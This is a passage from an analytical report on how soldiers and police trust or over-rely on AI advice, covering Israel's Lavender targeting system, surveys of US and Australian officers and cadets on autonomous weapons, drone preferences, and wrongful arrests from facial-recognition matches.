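Source data is also a limited explanation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that analysts and commanders must understand how and why a model produced both a target and its level of certainty, which the inputs alone may not show. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة إسرائيلية* ("Israeli study") reports on a paper by Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel, who argue that decision-makers can't reconstruct a system's reasoning even when they have the raw intelligence.

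Several accurate facts can also make a weak case look strong. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features that could raise a person's score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. An officer who sees all three may treat them as separate confirmations. But a family may change its address, phone and contacts simply because it fled its home. The officer needs to know how many civilians fit the same pattern, and whether the system has left out any evidence that the person is a civilian.

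Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If an explanation of a recommendation repeats an inaccurate record, it will make an officer more confident in a mistake.

### What officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the Lavender system learned the characteristics of known militants, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

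A second system, the Gospel, marks buildings as targets. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) takes its title from a comparison by Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, who said the machine produced 100 targets in one day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza. The figure counts proposed targets rather than strikes.

According to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's targets without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had chosen them.

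The 20-second figure comes from a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. B checked dozens of targets a day, only to confirm that each was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Other reports sometimes present this as a general practice. *Black Box Warfare*, as another reader quoted it on Schneier's blog, refers to "many operators" approving suggestions that quickly. Other sources agreed that officers had to check only the target's sex, which would not take long.

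This check could catch very few mistakes. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women but leaves 80 wrongly marked men among the remaining 980 people, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%. Listening to a man's voice for longer would not help an officer tell whether he had been wrongly marked.

The 10% error rate may not apply to the whole campaign either. B said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the score at which someone became a target, and that commanders shouted at them to produce more. A lower threshold adds people with lower scores, and more of them will probably be civilians. The rate also depends on who counts as a member of Hamas, and one source said that the training data had included civil defence workers.

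### Disputes over the reports

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian, which also reported the officers' accounts, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. The IDF denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and that it assesses collateral damage case by case.

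+972 has some evidence against the denial about prediction. It obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He also said that humans made the decisions. The lecture supports the claim that such a tool existed, but gives little information about how carefully officers checked its results during the war.

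The argument resumed in September 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary co-directed by Yuval Abraham, who had reported on AI targeting for +972. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for not independently verifying testimony and notes that its 24 anonymous witnesses discuss different subjects. They therefore do not all corroborate what B said. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its reporting drew on leaked classified documents and more than 100 sources, including senior commanders who had authorised strikes, according to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*.

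The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article, objects that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who produce assessments but don't make the final decision to strike. This objection is relevant to the 20 seconds because B said permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* also reports that air force and legal officials take part in targeting decisions.

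A later review catches a misidentification only if the reviewer checks who the target is. A lawyer might spend an hour weighing the value of killing a militant against the deaths of his neighbours. But if the lawyer assumes that intelligence staff have already confirmed the target's identity, the review will not protect a man whom the software has confused with someone else.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that Israeli officials describe how the tools and procedures were meant to work, while the newspapers' sources describe how people used them after the October 7 attack. As evidence of haste, he cites the military's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that about ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time. On those figures, each target could have had about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time, which is short but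 50 times as long as B's check.

A former US military lawyer replied in the comments that a lawyer doesn't have to review every file, so a shortage of lawyers doesn't prove that a military is careless. The 100 hours also ended well before the army is said to have approved Lavender for general use. Elliott's figures make it plausible that people rushed, but they don't test the claim about 20 seconds.

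### Why officers might distrust an AI and still approve its targets

Participants in the experiments could refuse a strike, but +972's sources said that officers had to treat Lavender's recommendations much like orders. An officer who doubted the system might therefore have approved its targets anyway, relying on it without trusting it. If the sources are right, the commanders who accepted a 10% error rate made the main decision to rely on Lavender, and they may have fully understood the risk.

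Some officers did trust the system. B reported trusting a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B also said that officers made more checks at first and stopped after finding that the system was usually right. An experiment with unfamiliar software can't show whether people who start out wary will become careless after a few hundred cases.

The two sets of evidence also concern different decisions. Participants in the experiments judged a whole strike, including the harm to civilians, and were most reluctant to follow the AI when that harm was high. B's 20-second check covered only the target's identity. Two of +972's sources said the army had already decided that it was permissible to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, the army had partly settled in advance the question that would probably have made individual officers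 hesitate most. The IDF denies making such assessments by category, and the Jerusalem Post reports that these figures never meant automatic approval.

Pressure from above may have left Israeli personnel even less room to hesitate, whereas a survey participant can reject a strike without having to explain it to anyone. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an essay that accuses Israel of genocide, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. According to that account, the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000.

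Checking each person properly would also have taken one officer more than 12,000 hours, assuming 20 minutes for each of 37,000 people, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. One of +972's sources defended the shortcut, saying that junior militants weren't worth the time and manpower.

Even strong algorithm aversion might do little to limit the number of strikes, because AI can propose so many. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the human-led process's targets and only 40% of the AI's, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the former and 7,300 from the latter. He and Yuval Shany argue that this increase is dangerous even when every target is lawful, since being unable to find or attack everything the law allowed has often helped restrain armies.

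A more accurate system can also make more mistakes if it produces many more targets. Levy and his colleague calculate that if AI cut the error rate by 90% but produced 300 times as many targets, it would make 30 times as many wrong identifications.

### The Australian shooting simulation

The Australian cadets who acted as gunners had more freedom than the officers +972 describes, and they could see the person they might shoot. AI-style labels did not significantly affect whether they made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both tend to assume soldiers will take its advice into account, which may be false.

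This experiment did define a right answer, so the researchers could tell better judgment from a greater willingness to fire. They recorded what was in the crosshair whenever a cadet clicked. Most of the cadets were in their third year and already knew shooting scenarios from training. Almost half had completed a course in military ethics.

The study had no human spotter for comparison, so it can't show algorithm aversion. In the blurrier clips of a stranger leaving a cabin, cadets did best with incorrect labels and worst with none. A box around an object might help by drawing attention to it, even if its label is wrong, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

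The cadets could rely on what they saw instead of the labels, but an officer looking at a Lavender score may have only records about the person to judge by. The cadets' indifference to the labels is therefore weak evidence that intelligence officers would ignore a score.

The officer is also further from the killing than the cadets, who had to put the crosshair on a man and click. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people blame a machine in part for a decision and so feel less guilty about it. B seems to have felt something similar, telling +972 that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier.

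## What makes service members willing to fight beside machines

Researchers can survey service members about which machines they would trust or deploy with, without needing a firing range or replica targeting system. Such surveys record stated attitudes, often towards weapons that nobody has built. But they let researchers separately vary features that always come together in a real robot, such as its accuracy and how much control a human keeps.

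### How a conjoint experiment works

Asking officers directly what matters reveals little, because nearly everyone says accuracy and safety are important. In a conjoint experiment, people instead rate whole systems whose features vary at random, and researchers work out the effect of each feature from the ratings.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used this method in October 2023 with senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly 100 of them gave usable answers, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's own summary of the survey. They imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer then read nine descriptions of the technology, one at a time, and rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Two of the descriptions might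 have looked like this:

| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground | Air |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection |
| Precision | Maximum | Moderate |
| Control | Fully autonomous | Shared between human and machine |
| Civilians killed | 0–2 | 200–220 |
| Soldiers saved | 20–22 | 0–2 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | Medium |
| Regulation | None | International |
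| Other country using it | China | France |

If an officer rates system A 4 and system B 2, nobody can tell why, because the systems differ in all nine features. But across more than 800 ratings, the fully autonomous systems have roughly the same mix of purposes, casualties and regulation as those under shared control. The effects of the other features roughly cancel out, so the difference between the average ratings estimates the effect of full autonomy. Converted from Lushenko's 0-to-1 scale, the averages were 3.36 for full autonomy and 3.72 for shared control, so full autonomy lowered trust by 0.36 points.

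### What changed the officers' trust

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust (points on the 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −1.24 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.44 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.36 |
| Full autonomy | Shared control | −0.36 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.28 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.20 |

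Civilian deaths had the largest effect, about three times that of precision or autonomy, and mattered more than the number of soldiers saved. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers, but distrusted any system that could kill a thousand civilians to save two soldiers.

Officers rated fully autonomous systems above the midpoint of 3 on average, so they did not reject full autonomy outright. Systems that killed the most civilians averaged just below the midpoint, at 2.88. Adding the effects in the table also suggests that officers would trust a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about as much as a moderately precise system under shared control.

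That trade-off probably doesn't hold for strikes, because officers' trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried them out. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems that have no human to hold accountable. If precision means the share of strikes that hit the right target, one in 20 would still hit the wrong one at 95%. But officers trusted systems under shared control more than manually operated ones, so more human control didn't always increase their trust.

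The officers trusted systems under US regulation almost as much as those under international regulation (3.64 against 3.68), so the results support regulation in general more than the international regulation Lushenko emphasises. Neither the type of platform nor the other country using the technology made a clear difference, even when that country was China or Russia. Officers who wanted Congress to approve military AI trusted it more, but this is only a correlation, and the evidence for it is weak (p < 0.10).

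These ratings may not measure trust in the sense of willingness to be vulnerable. The descriptions told officers how many civilians the system would kill, which a commander deciding whether to use it can't know. An officer could believe that a system will work as described and still give it a 1 because killing 200 civilians is wrong. Civilian deaths could therefore lower the ratings mostly through moral disapproval, while the effect of precision is easier to interpret as trust because precision concerns whether the machine will do its job.

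Random combinations can also be odd, such as a communications relay that kills hundreds of civilians. Lushenko argues that such combinations resemble the uncertainty of military planning, but officers may have found some of them hard to take seriously. The officers did answer consistently, giving the same rating 87% of the time when a description appeared twice.

### Strategic decisions

Lushenko presents the study as evidence about AI for strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis, but the officers read about a technology that Army forces use in a war. The Modern War Institute article describes the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that the same considerations probably apply at every level of war, and cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers had largely similar concerns. That may be right, but an officer could easily trust software to find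 a tank without trusting it to advise a president on whether to invade.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the same colleges that tested strategic use more directly. Lushenko randomly assigned officers to read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Trust in AI used for strategic decisions was 18.8% lower under machine oversight and 10.5% lower under human oversight than in the fifth group. Human oversight therefore appears to reduce officers' distrust of strategic AI without removing it.

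Officers also supported some systems more than they trusted them. Their support for AI that makes tactical decisions under machine oversight was about 6.5% higher than in the comparison group, and significantly higher than their trust in it. This can be reasonable, though Lushenko calls it a paradox. An officer may expect a cheap autonomous drone to fail often and still want the army to buy it, because the enemy has thousands of them. Armed forces may therefore adopt machines that their officers don't trust.

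The two experiments also seem to differ on how much foreign competition matters. In the five-group experiment, officers who thought that other countries' use of AI compels the United States to adopt it tended to trust it more. But telling officers in the conjoint experiment that China or Russia used a technology had no clear effect on their trust. Officers who already like AI may be more likely to believe that the United States has to keep up.

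### Future US officers

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The Modern War Institute article reports that the students trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less precise systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission.

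Experience could explain the difference, since many senior officers have seen equipment fail. But the groups also differ in age, education and how the military selected them. In the five-group experiment, more educated officers trusted AI less, so education may explain part of the difference.

Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow examined cadets' trust further in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Lushenko discussed this research with Sparrow and Henschke on the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, where he said cadets could be trained to trust and support AI that directs soldiers on the battlefield about as much as they already trust AI used for strategy.

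In the same podcast, Sparrow warned against deferring to young people because they grew up with computers. They may have learned that old fears were silly, or grown so used to the technology that they no longer notice its dangers. An attitude survey can't distinguish between the two. The West Point cadets in the aircraft task reported slightly more trust in AI than the public but followed its wrong advice less often, so people who say they trust AI don't necessarily use it carelessly.

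### Australian cadets and autonomous robots

The largest of these surveys found more reluctance, though less than its conclusion suggests. In early 2019, more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered questions about fighting beside robots, Galliott and Wyatt report in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24, and 27% were women. The article compares answers across the army, navy and air force but not between women and men.

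The survey asked how willing respondents would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". It described four kinds of "potentially lethal" robot:

1. A human operator controls every function. About 94% were willing or somewhat willing.
2. Human operators control the robot, but it can perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. About 87% were willing or somewhat willing.
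3. The robot uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to use force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight. Willingness fell to 51.7%.
4. The robot imitates human-level decision-making, creates and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes. Only 13.2% were fully willing.

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy beside the fourth robot, but their own figures show that only about 47% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, weighted by group size. The share was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force. They may have counted people who were unsure, as they do in a note about army cadets' discomfort with the third robot. If so, their majority combines people who were unwilling with people who had not decided.

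The wording also makes it hard to tell what respondents objected to. A cadet might refuse to serve with the fourth robot because it chooses its own tasks and works anywhere, so it could abandon the mission. A slim majority would deploy with the third robot, which already uses force without direct human oversight. These cadets seem to have been more comfortable with a machine that kills within limits set in advance than with one that sets its own goals.

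Wording affects civilians' answers too. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study in which Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and working better than remotely operated ones. In a 2019 poll, 59% of Australian civilians opposed autonomous weapons. That result doesn't show that cadets are more accepting than civilians, because the civilians answered about the weapons in general and the cadets answered about serving beside particular robots.

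The cadets also rated how important 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks were to their views. The benefits they most often rated as important were reducing harm to Australian forces, allied forces and civilians (83% to 89% for each). Only 26.5% rated lower costs as important, and fewer than 12% rated reducing harm to enemy combatants as important. Among the risks, more than 86% rated targeting accuracy as important, 83% safety, 75.5% loss of human control and 59.4% accountability problems.

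These ratings don't show how a cadet would trade one concern for another. Protecting civilians and protecting Australian troops both scored above 80%, so the ratings would barely help a commander choose between a robot that spares more civilians and one that saves more soldiers. The American officers had to weigh both concerns at once, and their ratings depended more on civilian deaths.

### Air controllers who preferred a pilot overhead

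In December 2017, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that US troops did not trust drones to support them in combat. They based this on a survey of about 450 people in 2014 and early 2015. Some were air controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and others were fires observers, who help locate targets. Respondents chose between crewed aircraft and drones in imagined scenarios.

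*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes a passage reporting that almost 90% of respondents preferred crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes a lower figure, 63%, for scenarios that were very dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack aircraft than ten remotely piloted aircraft.

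Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguish confidence that a drone can do a job from willingness to use it, which they call trust. They found no significant link between respondents' preferences and their experience controlling armed drones in combat. Preference for drones doubled among respondents who had more contact than average with drone pilots, but this could be chance (p = 0.11). Drones made up only 20% of the average respondent's experience directing aircraft, so the survey may have included too few people with drone experience to detect an effect.

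Anderson and colleagues, several of whom had flown Predator or Reaper drones, objected that the survey did not match how controllers behaved:

- In Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger-close", meaning so near to friendly forces that the strike could injure them.
- In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers made about 40% of the coalition's air strikes.
- More than 1,500 times, a drone crew used a laser to guide a weapon fired by another aircraft.

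This record is good evidence that some controllers would use a drone when friendly lives depended on it, which is trust by Macdonald and Schneider's definition. But it doesn't show that those controllers preferred drones. Suppose Reapers made 100 strikes in a battle, 70 of them danger-close, and crewed jets made 900, 250 of them danger-close. Although 70% of the Reapers' strikes were danger-close, controllers would have used Reapers for only 22% of all danger-close strikes (70 out of 320). A controller may also use a drone because no jet is available.

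Anderson and colleagues attribute controllers' choices to what each aircraft can do. A Reaper can watch an alley for hours and fire a small missile, while a jet can arrive quickly and destroy a building. Macdonald and Schneider offered only two options, so their results can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of having a pilot on board. A conjoint experiment could separate them by independently varying weapon size, time over the target and the pilot's location.

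The pilots also criticised the sample. Fires observers are not certified to control air strikes, and about half of the Marine Corps' controllers also crew piloted aircraft and may favour what they know. Macdonald and Schneider recruited people through other participants, which tends to bring in friends with similar views. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, though a preference of almost 90% would be hard to explain by sampling alone.

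Askonas and Howard, one of whom had directed air strikes in Iraq, add that fears of friendly fire from drones were misplaced. They count one confirmed drone strike on US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and dozens by crewed aircraft. But drones made only 7% of US Air Force strikes across the region in 2015 and 9% in 2016. If their share was similar throughout both wars, there would be 10 to 13 crewed incidents for every drone incident even if both kinds of aircraft were equally dangerous per strike. These counts don't suggest that drones were more dangerous, but one incident is too few to show that they were safer.

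### What the answers predict about conduct

Galliott and Wyatt expect units to ignore or leave behind machines they don't trust. For example, an Australian lieutenant who answered "unwilling" in the survey may deploy with a robot under orders, then keep it at the back of the column. The Fort Carson crews did many tasks by hand, which suggests this is plausible.

However, those crews had used their machine for weeks. Survey respondents have only read a paragraph about the robot, and their opinion may change the first time it gets stuck or finds a bomb. The surveys are probably more useful for predicting which features will cause arguments when a new machine arrives, such as full autonomy in strikes or the risk to civilians. None of the surveys above tested whether the ratings predict more than that, which researchers could do by surveying a unit before an exercise and then counting how often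 each person overrides the robot.

Some of the survey answers also go out of date faster than others. Anderson and colleagues compare Macdonald and Schneider's survey to a poll about aircraft carriers taken in 1940 and published in 1944. Some controllers objected mainly to the drone pilot's narrow view of the battlefield, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) calls the "soda straw" problem. They might change their minds once the cameras improved, but controllers who wanted a pilot to share their danger might not.

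Getting used to remotely piloted drones doesn't necessarily make people comfortable with autonomous ones. A Reaper has a human crew, so a controller who trusts it may mainly be trusting the crew members on the radio. The officers and cadets rated machines that act without a person in control, and years of working with Reaper crews would give them little evidence about whether to trust such machines.

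The war in Ukraine has again changed the comparison between drones and crewed aircraft. The Hoover Institution, where Schneider is a fellow, says the picture of drone warfare based on Predators and Reapers is out of date because cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles now dominate. Frontline soldiers fly many of the quadcopters themselves, so the pilot may be in the same trench as the people who need help. Macdonald and Schneider's respondents chose between a distant drone crew and a jet overhead, but a soldier in that trench may have no air support other than a quadcopter.

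## Police officers, robots and algorithmic advice

Most police robots don't make decisions. An officer steers the robot and watches its video, so the officer has to trust its motors, cameras and battery but can still judge the scene. Evidence that police over-rely on machines therefore comes mainly from software, especially from arrests of innocent people whom facial-recognition programs had misidentified.

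### Officers' attitudes to robots

In *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,194 officers in a northern Chinese city in May 2025. Each officer watched two 30-second simulations of humanoid robots. In one, a friendly-looking robot comforted a lost girl. In the other, a robot met a suspicious person in a dark alley, used facial recognition and gathered intelligence. On a scale from 1 to 6, support averaged 4.5 for the robot that comforted the girl and 4.6 for the robot in the alley.

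These officers supported the idea of police robots, but they never had to depend on one. Chen and colleagues describe the humanoid robots now in Chinese cities as largely symbolic, so few officers have probably had much experience with them. The researchers also suggest that the government's promotion of such technology may have raised support. The survey was anonymous, but it reached officers through internal police chat groups, so some may have given the answers they thought their employer wanted.

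Male officers supported both robots slightly more than female officers did, by about 0.14 points. The gap was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for self-rated AI knowledge and training, so men's greater familiarity with AI may explain it. But the gap also lost significance when they controlled instead for stress and officers' confidence in their own authority. Among the civilians who watched the armed guard robot, women responded more favorably than men.

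Officers can report high trust in a robot after driving it. For *Analyzing Human-Robot Trust in Police Work Using a Teleoperated Communicative Robot*, Bordbar, Salehzadeh and colleagues trained officers from four Alabama agencies to steer a small wheeled robot with a game controller and talk to people through it. Afterwards, the 37 officers who gave usable answers rated their trust in it at 5.43 out of 7. They had just finished training with the team that built the robot, and no comparison group tried a worse one. Officers who gave open-ended answers or joined focus groups about such robots have been more sceptical, though most thought the robots could improve communication.

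About two-thirds of the Alabama officers called battery life very important, and only 5% said the same of a humanlike appearance. These practical priorities make sense for a machine whose operator makes all the decisions.

Operators seem to be cautious about giving a robot more independence. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI robot dog to help with the excavation of drug labs*, Dutch police have used a remotely controlled Spot in drug-lab raids since 2021, on three or four missions a week, and plan to let it act autonomously. *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024) reports that operators liked being able to take control of a system that explored and mapped a drug lab by itself, but would have been more comfortable steering the robot by default and treating its autonomy as secondary. Some automatic functions, such as markers showing rooms they had missed, helped even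 while they steered. The soldiers at Fort Carson similarly drove their robots by hand but welcomed the map.

*Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with eight officers from five Virginia agencies about using robots to find missing people. The officers were short-staffed and open to help. The researchers concluded that robots would suit repetitive jobs such as re-checking sidewalks and the edges of water. Because the officers discussed a hypothetical fleet, the study can't show whether they would trust a robot's report that a street was empty.

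Bomb technicians use robots routinely, but researchers seem to have studied police technicians less than military ones. Julie Carpenter, for example, interviewed 23 military bomb-disposal personnel about their emotions towards the robots they used every day.

### Dutch officers and predicted escape routes

Unlike a remotely controlled robot, an AI that gives advice can contradict an officer's own view. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how 124 Dutch police officers respond to such advice. In an online survey, officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to block the suspects' escape. A mock AI, based on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

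The researchers had interviewed officers to find out which place police would normally prefer. For instance, officers expect cash-machine robbers to flee by highway in a fast car, so the place near the highway matched police judgment. The AI recommended one of the two places at random, with or without a short reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| | No reason given | Reason given |
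|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation matched police judgment** | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| **Recommendation went against it** | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Advice that matched police judgment raised trust by about 0.4 points (p = 0.003). Giving a reason had no significant effect, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 0.4, so reasons could matter as much as agreement does. The reasons were also weak. After the robbery, the AI argued for the less obvious place because this would stop suspects fleeing into the neighbouring town, which is hardly enough to outweigh an officer's experience.

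Even recommendations that went against police judgment scored well above the midpoint of 4, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

The study also leaves unclear how much agreement changed what officers did. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so an extra 0.4 points would raise the chance from 50% to only about 52%. Agreement may affect decisions in other ways, but the main analysis doesn't compare how often officers followed the two kinds of recommendation. The researchers also left out of the analysis a group that got no recommendation, whose choices could have shown how often the AI changed officers' minds.

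*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations on retired police officers and members of the public who used predictive policing software. Explanations combining text and visuals raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any kind of explanation increased trust among citizens using digital public services. Those citizens may have had no professional opinion to weigh against the explanation.

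### Why selective trust weakens a second opinion

Selective trust means believing advice when it confirms what you already think and discounting it otherwise. An officer with selective trust keeps a wrong hunch despite contrary advice from the software, while automation bias may lead an officer to give up a correct hunch because the software's advice contradicts it.

Some of this is reasonable. Suppose an officer picks the right escape route in 70 of 100 cases, the software picks it in 80, and their mistakes are independent.

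| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Officer wrong** | 24 | 6 |

When the officer and the software agree, the software is right in 56 of 62 cases, or 90%. When they disagree, it is right in 24 of 38, or 63%. A sensible officer would therefore trust the software more when it agrees, so the gap in the Dutch ratings doesn't prove bias.

Ignoring the software in the 38 disagreements is a mistake. An officer who does so gets 70 cases right, the same as without the software, but feels surer of 62 answers, including 6 wrong ones. An officer who always follows the software gets 80 right. An officer who treats each disagreement as a reason to look again, perhaps by checking a traffic camera, could get as many as 94 right.

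The software's second opinion is even less useful if it learned from the police. Selten and colleagues warn that AI can reproduce human biases. Suppose that 16 of the software's 20 mistakes, instead of 6, fall on cases the officer also gets wrong. The two then agree more often, in 82 cases, but about 20% of their shared answers are wrong instead of 10%.

The suspects in the Dutch experiment were imaginary, so there was no right answer about their escape route. The experiment therefore can't show whether selective trust did any harm, and it can't rule out automation bias.

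### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

The Dutch officers could form an opinion from their experience of how suspects flee. A detective with a blurry picture of a stranger often has no suspect in mind, so the first suggestion comes from the software. If the detective then discounts whatever contradicts that suggestion, he or she will stick to the software's mistake the way officers stick to their own hunches.

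Facial-recognition software compares a picture with a database of faces and returns the closest ones. If the culprit isn't in the database, the closest face belongs to an innocent person who looks similar. Police guidance commonly treats a match as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence.

Officers have often made arrests without checking facial recognition matches against other evidence. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined how US police departments use the software. According to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, 23 departments had records detailed enough to show whether officers had sought other evidence, and 15 of them had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

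Individual cases show what officers failed to check, though several of these accounts come from lawsuits that courts have not yet decided:

- **Reno, Nevada.** A casino's system matched a visitor to a man it had banned. The visitor carried a driver's licence with his photo and a different name. The officer suspected a conspiracy with someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles and arrested him. According to the complaint described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none.
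- **Maryland.** In a recorded interview in 2021, a woman offered to take a polygraph test and said that relatives could give her an alibi, The Daily Record (2026) reports. She spent six months in jail. Detectives hadn't checked whether she, an Oklahoma resident, had been anywhere near Maryland, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*.
- **New York.** A report on the match warned that it was "not probable cause to arrest". Detectives put the man's photo in a lineup, and the victim picked him. They didn't check his phone records, alibi or employer, according to ZME Science's *NYC man was jailed for days because of a blurry CCTV image*.
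- **Fargo, North Dakota.** A Tennessee woman spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank thefts. Her lawsuit says that the detective never reviewed travel or financial records placing her in Tennessee, and ignored a neck tattoo that the suspect lacked (Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* summarises the complaint). The city acknowledged errors in March 2026, but police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).
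- **Jacksonville Beach, Florida.** Police arrested a man who lived more than 300 miles away. His complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, says that officers "built a case to confirm" the match and never considered that the suspect was reportedly a regular customer at the restaurant where the crime took place.

The New York lineup was not independent of the software's match, because the software had chosen the man for his resemblance to the person on camera, and a witness who had seen that person was likely to pick him too. The lineup had the same weakness as the Israeli officer's check that each of Lavender's targets was a man, since a wrongly chosen person would probably pass either one.

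Officers don't always rely on a match because they trust it. The Reno officer said he had made up to hundreds of such arrests under department policy, and his supervisor told him to make this one. In the Fargo case, according to the lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The plaintiff had spent time in jail over a bad check before showing that he wasn't at the bank. The ruling denies the detective automatic protection from the lawsuit at this stage, but it doesn't decide whether he broke the law.

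### What the arrests can't show about frequency

By September 2026, there were at least 16 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, according to an expert quoted by Attack of the Fanboy. The true number is probably higher. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025), which summarizes the Post's investigation, notes that most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software. People who plead guilty or never learn about the match also won't appear in the count.

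Even a complete count of arrests based on false matches wouldn't show how often officers over-rely on the software. Suppose newspapers reported all 16 such arrests. If the software had given police 1,000 false matches, and officers had checked and dropped the rest, they would have followed wrong advice 1.6% of the time. If it had given them only 20, the rate would be 80%.

The figure of 15 departments out of 23 doesn't give a rate either, because it counts departments rather than arrests, and some of the people they arrested may have been guilty. The cases do show that officers sometimes ignore strong evidence against a match. To find out how often, researchers could give detectives old cases with known culprits, attach a wrong match to half of the cases, and record what each detective checks before asking for a warrant.

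### Armed robots and remote control

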